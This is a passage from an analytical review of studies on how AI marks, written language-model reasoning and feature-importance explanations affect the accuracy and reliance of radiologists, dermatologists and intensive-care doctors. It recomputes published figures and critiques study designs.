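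The scores beside the marks may have reassured readers. In one normal mammogram that AuntMinnie shows, the AI marked three places with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when reading unaided, but only two did with the AI. A reader already worried about a patch of tissue may take a score of 35 as evidence that it is probably harmless. The mark would then draw attention to the patch while the score lowered suspicion, and an experiment that always shows both can't separate these effects.

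When the AI misses a cancer, there is usually no explanation, such as a heat map or circle, for the radiologist to check. The fall from 71% to 39% is therefore better evidence about radiologists' trust in the AI when it marks nothing than about the persuasiveness of its explanations.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single lump in the lung. They read the set first with boxes marking suspected lumps and then, at least two weeks later, without the boxes. The researchers drew the boxes to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists these figures. Of the 120 X-rays with a lump, 96 had a box on the lump, 12 had a box in the wrong place, and 12 had no box. Of the 60 X-rays without a lump, 12 had a false box.

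The gaze analysis covers only the 96 correct boxes. With boxes, the radiologists looked at the lump 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole X-ray and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. So a correct box did not stop them from looking elsewhere.

Practice may explain part of this, because the session with boxes always came first. In the second session, the radiologists may have worked faster because they had already read all 180 X-rays. For two of the three radiologists, more of the eye-tracking data failed quality checks in the second session, and the researchers had to drop the affected X-rays from the comparison.

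One radiologist's decisions show why broad coverage isn't the same as independent review. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| X-rays | Correct with boxes | Correct without boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 96 lumps with a correct box | 95 | 79 |
| 12 lumps with no box | 2 | 8 |
| 12 lumps with a box elsewhere | 0 | 8 |
| 48 without a lump or a box | 47 | 31 |
| 12 without a lump but with a false box | 2 | 7 |
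| All 180 | 146 (81%) | 133 (74%) |

With boxes, this radiologist agreed with the display about 95% of the time and found only 2 of the 24 lumps the display had missed, compared with 16 of those 24 without boxes. Yet their overall accuracy rose by 7 points, because copying the display, which was right 80% of the time, was more accurate than their unaided reading, which was right 74% of the time. Group A showed the same pattern in the invented example of 100 X-rays.

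The same radiologist covered slightly more of the lungs when a correct box was on the screen (a median of 53%, up from 47%). Based on the gaze data alone, the boxes might seem to have made this person more thorough. The main analysis left out the X-rays with missed lumps, where a narrower search would have done the most harm.

The other two radiologists did not follow the boxes in this way. Between them, they found 30 of the 48 lumps that the boxes had missed, compared with 25 without boxes. Their median times per X-ray were 13 and 15 seconds, compared with 5 for the radiologist who copied the boxes. Fast readers may be more likely to rely on boxes, but three radiologists are too few to establish that.

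### Trainees who changed their route

In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues studied the order in which radiologists looked at things. Six trainees and six experts in chest imaging read X-rays without AI, then with it, then without it again. The AI marked findings on the image and gave confidence scores.

The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 squares and recorded the order in which a radiologist looked at them. They compared these sequences using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of additions, removals and replacements that turns one sequence into another, scaled for length. For example, if a trainee looks at squares A, B, C, D on one X-ray and A, C, D, E on the next, removing B and adding E makes the sequences match. The distance is 2, or 0.5 when divided by the four squares in each sequence. A radiologist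 who follows the same route every time scores 0, and the researchers treat low scores as a sign of systematic viewing.

Trainees became markedly less systematic with AI and remained so after it was removed, while experts did not change significantly. The change also differed significantly between the two groups, which is stronger evidence of a real difference than a significant change in only one group.

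Medical schools teach a fixed route so that students don't forget parts of the image, so the result raises concern about training. But a radiologist who checks each AI mark and then resumes the usual route will also score as less systematic, since the marks are in different places on different X-rays. The distance measures how much the route varies, not whether the trainee skipped anything. The lasting change is harder to explain by trainees checking marks, because by then there were no marks to check. Fatigue or boredom could have caused it, and a group that read all three rounds without AI would have helped to rule that out.

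*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice without marks on the image. Eight junior readers reported chest X-rays from intensive care, first in their own words, then on a blank form, and finally on a form the AI had already filled in. Agreement with experts rose when the AI filled in the form, but gaze did not differ significantly between the two forms. With both, readers concentrated on the regions the form covered and tended to look less at the tops of the lungs. An ordinary checklist can therefore narrow a reader's search even without AI.

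### The same advice with and without an explanation

One eye-tracking experiment does separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, which were right on 18 X-rays and wrong on six. Half the participants could also open a card that named a region to check and described what fluid looks like there, such as a blunted angle at the lung's lower edge. The card had no heat map, confidence score or diagnosis.

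When the recommendation was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the AI's output and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. They also seemed less inclined to accept wrong advice without checking, although the researchers call that analysis exploratory. These results match the prediction that explanations help clinicians check the AI's advice. Different people used the two versions of the screen, so practice can't explain the difference.

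The result depends on an explanation card that describes which features would confirm or refute the finding, so the card may help in ways that a plain box does not. The task was also a single yes-or-no question about one kind of abnormality. Han and colleagues treated the whole X-ray as one area, so their main measures can't show whether participants looked beyond the region on the card or only returned to it.

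### Why the gaze results conflict

Radiologists looked at less of the image with AI in the Dutch mammography experiment and more of it in the chest X-ray experiment with boxes. The order of sessions could explain this difference, because each group looked at less of the image in its second session.

| Experiment | Order | Gaze in the later session or sessions |
|---|---|---|
| *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* | Unaided, then AI | Less of the breast covered |
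| Taib and colleagues | Unaided, then AI | Fewer fixations per second when the AI missed a cancer |
| *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* | Boxes, then unaided | Less of the lungs covered |
| Belde and colleagues | Before, with, then after AI | Less systematic in trainees, no significant change in experts |
| Khoobi and colleagues | Own words, form, then AI-filled form | Fewer eye movements over the X-ray |

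Practice can't be the whole explanation. The Dutch radiologists took no less time in their second session and looked at cancers for longer, which people merely hurrying through familiar images wouldn't do. The British readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, whereas practice should have affected every mammogram. Still, none of these five experiments varied the order, so the size of the effect on coverage is unknown.

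The two coverage figures also come from different kinds of images. The chest X-ray figure covers only images on which a box correctly marked a lump, while the Dutch figure averages over all 150 mammograms, including 47 that the AI rated low risk. In the Dutch experiment, radiologists spent more time reading when the AI rated a mammogram suspicious and less when it did not. Perhaps radiologists search more when the AI flags something and less when it doesn't. If so, the AI's average effect on searching depends on how many images it flags, and the danger of searching too little is greatest on images where it flags nothing.

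That matters for screening, where cancer is rare. Half of the mammograms in the Dutch experiment and two-thirds of those in the British one showed cancer, but the Dutch screening programme found it in only 0.72% of the women it screened in 2024. In practice, the AI would rate far more examinations as low risk, and nearly all of those it left unmarked would be free of cancer. Radiologists might therefore come to rely on it more than the volunteers in these experiments did.

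By a rough calculation, an AI would have to mark more than about 84% of cancers to raise radiologists' sensitivity. With AI, Dutch radiologists recalled 6 percentage points more of the cancers that it rated very high risk, while British readers found 32 points fewer of the cancers that it missed. If q is the share of cancers the AI marks, the change in sensitivity is 6q − 32(1 − q), which is zero when q is about 0.84. By this estimate, an AI that marks 90% of cancers would raise sensitivity by about 2 points, and one that marks 75% would lower it by 3.5. The two figures come from different systems and readers, so the break-even point could easily be well above or below 84%.

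Experience protected readers somewhat in Belde's experiment but not much elsewhere. The British readers had a median of 14 years' practice, yet the number of cancers they found still fell by nearly half when the AI missed them. In the Dutch experiment, the two most experienced radiologists were among those whose coverage fell most. Experts may scan an image in their usual way and still defer to the AI about what they find.

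A later experiment by Gommers avoided the problem of order by having nine radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI in a random sequence of sessions. The researchers included extra cases in which the AI's score was misleading. On those cases, the area under the curve fell from 0.38 unaided to 0.23 or 0.21 with AI, depending on the display. The unaided figure is already below 0.5, so these images tended to mislead radiologists even without AI. For cancers that the AI scored too low to mark, radiologists recalled 27% of the women unaided and 20% or 12% with AI, but the difference was not significant and the percentages imply only nine such cancers.

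The researchers also recorded eye movements and plan to analyse them. If radiologists looked at those nine cancers for as long with AI as without it, the AI probably changed their judgement more than their search.

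## Written reasoning from language models in radiology

A circle on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, whereas a written explanation gives reasons for a diagnosis. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can write one within seconds, and many accept images as well as text. A radiologist might use the explanation to find a flaw in the AI's answer, or might accept the answer because the explanation reads well.

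Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats on 101 US radiologists. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, and each diagnosed the same 20 patients online. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a public quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is multiple choice, but the radiologists typed their own diagnoses.

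The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI, 24 to see a plain answer, 30 to see a ranked list of five diagnoses, and 23 to see step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote all the advice, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, inflamed right eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and abnormal vertebrae. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented layer of the eye, and it had spread.

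| Format | Average length | AI's diagnosis right | What the AI wrote about this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 63 words | 15 of 20 cases | Cancer that has spread, probably from the right eye and possibly from a melanoma there; a short restatement of the scan findings |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 13 of 20 for the first diagnosis, 16 of 20 for any of the five | Metastatic carcinoma, then orbital lymphoma, inflammation of the eye socket, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis; a sentence or two on why each is likely or unlikely |
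| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 16 of 20 cases | Melanoma of the eye that has spread; six headed points on her symptoms, scans and history |

The plain answer often came with a brief rationale, so the experiment compares a long explanation with a very short one and may understate what the reasoning added. A bigger problem is that GPT-4 produced a new answer for each format, so the groups differed in the advice they received as well as in how it was explained. For this woman, the three formats gave different diagnoses, and the list left out melanoma.

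The reasoning was also weaker than it looked. One of its six points is headed "Pathological Confirmation" but mentions only that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. The case description doesn't include the tissue findings, so there was no pathological confirmation to cite.

| Format | Change in accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
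| Ranked list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (p = 0.004). The interval for the first difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the advantage over a plain answer could be anywhere from negligible to large.

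### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think the gain came mainly because radiologists could better judge the AI's answer when they could follow its reasoning. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, adds that short answers and lists without explanation can lead to misplaced confidence in the AI.

If that were right, radiologists who saw the reasoning should have followed wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the plain answer. The researchers counted how often each group's diagnosis matched the AI's and graded whether each explanation was correct. For the list, the figures refer to its first diagnosis.

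| AI's diagnosis | AI's explanation | Followed: plain answer | Followed: ranked list | Followed: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the AI about 30% of the time, whether they saw the plain answer or the reasoning. The misplaced confidence that LMU Klinikum describes appeared with the list but not with the plain answer.

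The second row also fits poorly with the researchers' account. If radiologists were checking the steps, they should have followed correct diagnoses less often when the reasoning contained an error, but they followed them slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). Spitzer and colleagues themselves note that the correctness of the explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice.

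The percentages and group sizes allow a closer check, because for these two formats they fit only one set of counts.

| | Plain answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 320 of 360 (88.9%) | 340 of 368 (92.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice | 34 of 120 (28.3%) | 28 of 92 (30.4%) |

Radiologists agreed with a correct answer from the AI in 66.7% of 480 diagnoses in the plain-answer group and 73.9% of 460 in the reasoning group. This 7.2-point difference accounts for the reasoning group's whole measured advantage, since diagnoses that radiologists got right despite wrong advice contributed almost nothing. About 4.4 of the points came from the AI being right in one more case out of 20 in the reasoning group, and the other 2.8 came from radiologists following correct advice a little more often.

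The reasoning group may still have been slightly better at catching errors. It received less wrong advice, so an equal contribution from fewer cases implies a slightly higher success rate in those cases. But the improvement can't have been large. Spitzer and colleagues report that the AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the reasoning group must have scored below 80%. Since 73.9 points came from following right advice, at most about 6 came from correcting the AI. So when the AI was wrong, the radiologists rejected its diagnosis about 70% of the time but reached the right one no more than about 30% of the time.

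These counts are small. If each diagnosis is treated as independent, the reasoning could have made participants about 10 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice or about 14 points more likely. The wrong advice also came from only five cases in one group and four in the other. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect of reasoning on error-catching, but it does show that the gain in accuracy is poor evidence for one.

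### Two checks for differences in the AI's accuracy

Spitzer and colleagues knew that the AI's accuracy varied with the format, and they tried to separate the two in two ways.

They first used a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Reasoning still had an advantage after this adjustment. With it, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high as with the plain answer (p = 0.016) and 2.8 times as high as with the list (p < 0.001).

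But the adjustment treats all wrong advice as alike, although the wrong diagnoses concerned partly different patients in each group, and some were probably easier to recognize as wrong than others. A "wrong explanation" also means something different in each format. Judging by the published percentages, the graders found fault with the reasoning behind 8 of the longer format's 16 correct diagnoses, but with the explanation behind only 2 of the plain format's 15. A long argument has more room for error, and an error in one of six points may matter less than one in a two-sentence rationale.

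For the second check, the researchers kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The sentence that reports the results is garbled. It lists two accuracies for the plain-answer group, 89.58% and 77.60%, but the second belongs to the group without AI, for which it is also listed. All four percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases.

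| Group | Correct in the eight comparable cases |
|---|---|
| No AI | 149 of 192 (77.6%) |
| Plain answer | 172 of 192 (89.6%) |
| Ranked list | 230 of 240 (95.8%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 173 of 184 (94.0%) |

The researchers report no significant effect of reasoning here. It no longer has an advantage over the list, and it beats the plain answer by 4.4 points, with a rough interval from 1 point worse to 10 points better. This check is better controlled than the first because the radiologists judged the same patients with equally good advice, but eight cases are too few to detect a modest benefit.

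These eight cases also barely test whether clinicians catch the AI's errors, because the AI was very probably right in all of them. If it had been wrong in even one, the list group would have had to correct it at least 20 times out of 30, which is unlikely because that group usually followed wrong first diagnoses. In the remaining 12 cases, the formats differed in whether the diagnosis or the explanation was correct, so comparing the formats there partly means comparing better and worse advice.

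Further adjustments weaken the result somewhat. After the researchers accounted for radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the difference between the reasoning and the plain answer was no longer significant (p = 0.081). When they instead adjusted for the time taken and the length of the AI's text and the radiologist's reply, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. The 2.5-point figure is hard to interpret because step-by-step explanations are naturally long, so adjusting for length may remove part of the format's effect.

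### Why a list might narrow the options

In this experiment, participants followed wrong advice far more often when it came with a list of possible diagnoses than with either of the other formats. This is surprising because doctors learn to write such lists to avoid anchoring on their first idea.

Spitzer and colleagues explain this with research on fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. People who see one tend to overlook causes missing from it, and the researchers suggest that a longer list looks more complete. A radiologist who sees five named diagnoses may assume the answer is among them and stop thinking of others. Step-by-step reasoning follows a single path, so a radiologist who finds an error in it is still free to consider any other diagnosis.

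This account is plausible in the case of the woman with the eye mass. None of the five diagnoses was melanoma, and the text dismissed four of them, which made it seem that metastatic carcinoma had been chosen after a thorough comparison. Pham and colleagues expect an explanation that includes a strong alternative diagnosis to widen a doctor's thinking, but four weak alternatives may narrow it.

But the account doesn't explain why radiologists stayed with the first diagnosis. The first diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, and in 3 of those the right diagnosis was second on the list, so a radiologist who considered only the five options could still have chosen it. The ranking may have anchored radiologists, who may have treated the first diagnosis as the AI's answer and given the other four little weight. Showing the same five diagnoses in random order to some radiologists would test this.

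The researchers also say that, unlike the transparent reasoning, the list gives no explicit reasoning for each option. But their example of the list includes a short justification for every diagnosis, so the two formats can't differ only in whether they give reasons.

Some of the 80% may not be over-reliance. Metastatic carcinoma is close to the correct diagnosis for a patient whose melanoma has spread, and a radiologist could have reached it without AI. A fairer estimate would subtract how often the radiologists without AI gave the same wrong diagnoses, as in *Beyond AI advice*. Spitzer and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could do this calculation.

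### Stronger models and more persuasive reasons

In November 2025, the radiologists in this experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed it.

With a more accurate model, the formats would differ less in how often they were right, and that difference produced more than half of the reasoning group's advantage over the plain answer. The list would also lead to fewer errors. If, for example, radiologists followed 80% of wrong advice with a list and 30% with reasoning, an AI that was wrong in 25 cases out of 100 would cause 20 errors with the list and 7.5 with reasoning. An AI that was wrong in 5 cases out of 100 would cause 4 and 1.5. Spitzer and colleagues accept that a list may suit a more accurate model.

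This calculation assumes that radiologists would follow wrong advice as often as before. They might follow it more often, because a better model is likely to write better arguments for its remaining mistakes.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study led by Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University Hospital. Ten readers judged 100 chest cases with suggestions and rationales from OpenAI's models, and the researchers scored the quality of each rationale. When the rationales were better, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model suggested a synovial sarcoma when the patient had a solitary fibrous tumour. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion.

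Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, and a wrong diagnosis that fits most of the findings naturally comes with a better rationale, so readers might have found the same diagnosis convincing without one.

Song's team also found a large gap between diagnosing from text and from images. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while the older GPT-4o was right in 27% from the images themselves. Those are different models, but RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a similar gap when the same models did both tasks. They averaged 84.8% on text-only questions and 59.5% on questions with images.

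In the eye case from Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the written description already stated what the scans showed. The radiologists and GPT-4 could concentrate on interpreting the findings, whereas in ordinary practice a radiologist must first notice them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether written reasoning makes radiologists search an image less thoroughly.

When the model depends on a clinician's description, it can't independently check whether that description is right. Severin Schramm's team at the Technical University of Munich tested language-model assistance with brain MRI. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that the model was more accurate when more experienced readers supplied its input, though those readers gained the least from its help. If a novice describes a scan badly, the model may repeat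 the mistake in a well-argued explanation.

### What radiologists and other physicians say about written reasons

*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI labels alone with labels plus full reasoning, which comes close to isolating the effect of the explanation. But only two radiologists took part, with ten chest X-rays. They saw each X-ray first unaided, then with the labels, and then with the reasoning, with only a short distraction between viewings.

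The radiologists preferred the reasoning on nearly every question. They wrote reports on abnormal X-rays in about 2.5 minutes with it, compared with 5.5 minutes without AI. However, the reasoning came with a finished report that they could paste and edit, and they had already read the X-ray twice by then. They also agreed that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but people who have been biased usually don't know it, and the researchers did not score the radiologists' diagnoses.

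One radiologist's comment shows how an AI's written reasoning could lead a reader to consider other diagnoses. The radiologist reconsidered a case after the AI connected an enlarged heart with widespread haze in the lungs and suggested heart failure. That would be the right suggestion for the 70-year-old whose X-ray is labeled "pneumonia". But if his heart were normal and he did have pneumonia, an equally fluent paragraph about heart failure could do harm.

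The way this model learned to reason is a cause for caution. In the last stage of training, the researchers rewarded it for naming the right abnormalities in the right layout and penalised it for writing fewer than 400 tokens (words or fragments of words). The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was true, so a model trained this way could reach the right label with a poor argument and still receive the full reward.

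Some models write reasoning that contradicts their own conclusions. *HERO* (2026), a paper on training a chest X-ray model to avoid such conflicts, gives examples from two earlier systems. One wrote that nothing in the image suggested pneumonia and then labelled it pneumonia. The other ruled out fluid and air around the lung and then reported both. A radiologist could catch these errors just by reading the text. A false argument that agrees with its conclusion is harder to catch, because the radiologist has to compare it with the image.

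*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports radiologists' ratings of a similar model for CT scans. Radiologists gave an average score of 4.75 out of 5 to the statement that the reasoning was correct about key observations, but only 2.60 to the statement that the AI had found something they had missed. The paper describes these results as preliminary perceptions and says that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

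In the survey by Wagner and Schlippe, physicians found a written report as easy to understand as a box on the image, and the two together easiest (4.2 out of 5). But even with both, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were wrong and another 20% partly wrong, in a test where half of the AI's diagnoses were wrong. In one example in the paper, the AI's diagnosis is a partly collapsed lung, but the report beneath it describes a small pocket of air beside the lung and otherwise clear lungs. The physicians were rating ease of understanding, and they can evidently find a report easy to understand without finding it correct.

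### Skin lesions and primary care physicians

In a larger experiment on skin disease, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 photographs each, as reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The AI was right on an average of 9.5 of the 12 photographs, so the physicians received both right and wrong advice. The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

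The task was hard, and without AI the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, therefore writes that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The confidence interval runs from about 21 points worse with written explanations to 4 points better. This result is more a failure to repeat the 7.2-point advantage that Spitzer and colleagues found than a contradiction of it, and it comes from a different specialty and a different model.

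Wrong predictions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation, but that accuracy was only 11.5% to begin with and could not have fallen much. The result is therefore weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians resist the AI's errors. About half of the physicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction, and each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If they were as accurate on those photographs as on the others, they began with only about 22 correct diagnoses that wrong advice could overturn, or five or six for each type of explanation. The accuracy score also would not change if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, although a patient might then receive a different unnecessary treatment.

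The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more, is better evidence that expertise matters. Even among physicians, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points when they saw the AI's advice and written explanation before making their own diagnosis.

Written explanations may have helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. Physicians who recognize when they might be wrong can ask a dermatologist, which helps even if their first diagnosis is no more accurate.

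Xu and colleagues also tested 623 laypeople, who correctly told melanomas from harmless moles about 70% of the time unaided. Their accuracy had more room to fall, and the persuasive effect was clear. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. Since the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images, the net-effect formula gives 0.83 × 4.8 − 0.17 × 6.5, or about +2.9 points, which matches the measured difference. Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern with used-car prices.

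Specialists can also be misled when the written evidence looks sound. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions unaided and then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

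| Physician's view of the cited passages | Switched to the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians checked the AI's answers against the passages. When they found no support for the AI's answer, they nearly always kept their own right answer. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer about two-thirds of the time. Doctors in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues responded similarly to sensible-looking heat maps.

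Every physician saw the passages, so the experiment can't show how many would have switched after seeing the answer alone. It's also uncertain whether the passages changed physicians' minds, because a physician who already finds the AI's answer convincing may read a vague passage as support for it. To settle this, the researchers would need to show the same wrong answers with supportive passages to some physicians, with irrelevant passages to others, and with no passages to the rest.

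## Intensive-care prescribing on screen

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure may fall dangerously low. Intensive-care doctors raise it with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They set a dose of each and adjust it as the patient responds. Extra fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. If the 70-year-old with heart failure developed sepsis, fluid given to raise his blood pressure might make it harder for him to breathe.

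No test can show that a patient needed 150 ml of fluid an hour rather than 250. Each patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody sees how they would have done on another. Guidelines recommend starting with about 30 ml per kilogram of body weight (2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg) and adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, but they also recommend adapting treatment to the patient. In a bedside simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors' first doses varied widely even though they had the same information.

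Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used hospital records to look for better doses of fluid and vasopressor. Their system, the AI Clinician, uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions tend to lead to rewards, with survival counted as a reward and death as a penalty. The researchers split the records of about 17,000 patients into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, giving 25 combinations. For each group, the software estimates how patients would fare after each combination and recommends the one with the best estimated outcome.

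In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had given the doses the AI would have recommended. This doesn't prove that the AI's doses save lives, because doctors may give unusual doses to patients who are already dying. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) note that critics found early systems of this kind recommended nonsensical treatments and undertreated the sickest patients, and that no such system has entered practice. The AI Clinician had, however, begun a prospective evaluation in four British units, according to *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal, 2022).

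### What the explanation explained

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. The doctors had a median of 11 years' experience. Each worked through 16 on-screen cases, the first four for practice, and saw different patients under each of four conditions. In one condition, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw either the range of doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation.

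The explanation was a form of feature importance, which ranks the measurements that supposedly counted most. The AI Clinician assigns a patient to whichever of the 750 groups has the most similar average measurements. The screen listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the group's average. Here is an invented example with four measurements. The gap between the patient's value and the group's average is divided by the measurement's usual spread, which puts all four gaps on one scale.

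| Measurement | Patient | Group average | Usual spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 118 | 116 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.2 | 37.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Lactate (mmol/l) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 55 | 65 | 10 | 1.0 |

If the list had room for three measurements, it would show heart rate, temperature and lactate. It would leave out blood pressure, which doctors rely on when deciding whether to give a vasopressor, because this patient's blood pressure is unusually low for the group. Temperature would be included even if it were about 37 °C in hundreds of other groups and so did little to distinguish them.

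Such a list shows how the patient is typical of the group, but not why the software recommends a particular dose for that group, which a doctor would need to know to check the advice. Several participants said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible as reasons. Cinà and colleagues expected explanations to work better with numbers in a record than with images, but this explanation gave doctors little to verify.

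### How far the doses moved

For each patient, the researchers compared the doses in each condition with those of doctors who saw only the patient's data.

| What doctors also saw | Average shift in fluid | Average shift in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h (p = 0.87) | 0.04 µg/kg/min (p = 0.20) |
| AI advice | 90 ml/h (p = 0.002) | 0.05 µg/kg/min (p = 0.010) |
| AI advice with feature importance | 85 ml/h (p = 0.007) | 0.05 µg/kg/min (p = 0.002) |

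The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, and the explanation had no measurable further effect. The vasopressor result is the less certain of the two, because Nagendran and colleagues had found no significant shift in an earlier analysis of 85 doctors.

The shifts look larger than the AI's real influence because the researchers counted 50 ml/h more and 50 ml/h less as the same shift, so chance differences can't cancel out. If doctors' doses for one patient had a standard deviation of 150 ml/h, two groups of ten doctors with identical information would differ by about 54 ml/h on average. The shift among doctors who saw their peers' doses was 70 ml/h, but with a p-value of 0.87, it isn't good evidence that those doses influenced them. Because the measure ignores direction, it doesn't by itself show that doctors moved towards the AI's dose.

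The experiment also doesn't show that doctors trust software more than colleagues. The peers' doses were real, and they differed in size from the AI's. If they were closer to what participants would have prescribed anyway, participants who followed them would have changed their prescriptions less.

Comparing advice with and without the explanation is fairer because the recommendations came from the same system, but the result is imprecise. If the published standard deviations describe variation across the 24 patients, the explanation could have made the shift in fluid anywhere from about 45 ml/h smaller to 35 ml/h larger, and an effect of that size would matter to some patients.

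Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanation had so little effect. The advice alone may have persuaded everyone it could, the explanation may have been too basic, or doctors may have settled early on a habit of using or ignoring it. They may also have hardly read it, in which case it could do little to anchor them or help them catch errors. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), 42 British clinicians decided whether hospital patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, and they used the AI's explanations only 9% of the time when they were available.

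Doctors in training rated the usefulness of the feature list 2.2 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice, so Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. The conclusion is sensible, but the test behind it is weak because they measured adherence as the distance between the doctor's dose and the AI's. A doctor who would have chosen the AI's dose anyway scores as perfectly adherent.

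### Anchoring without a right answer

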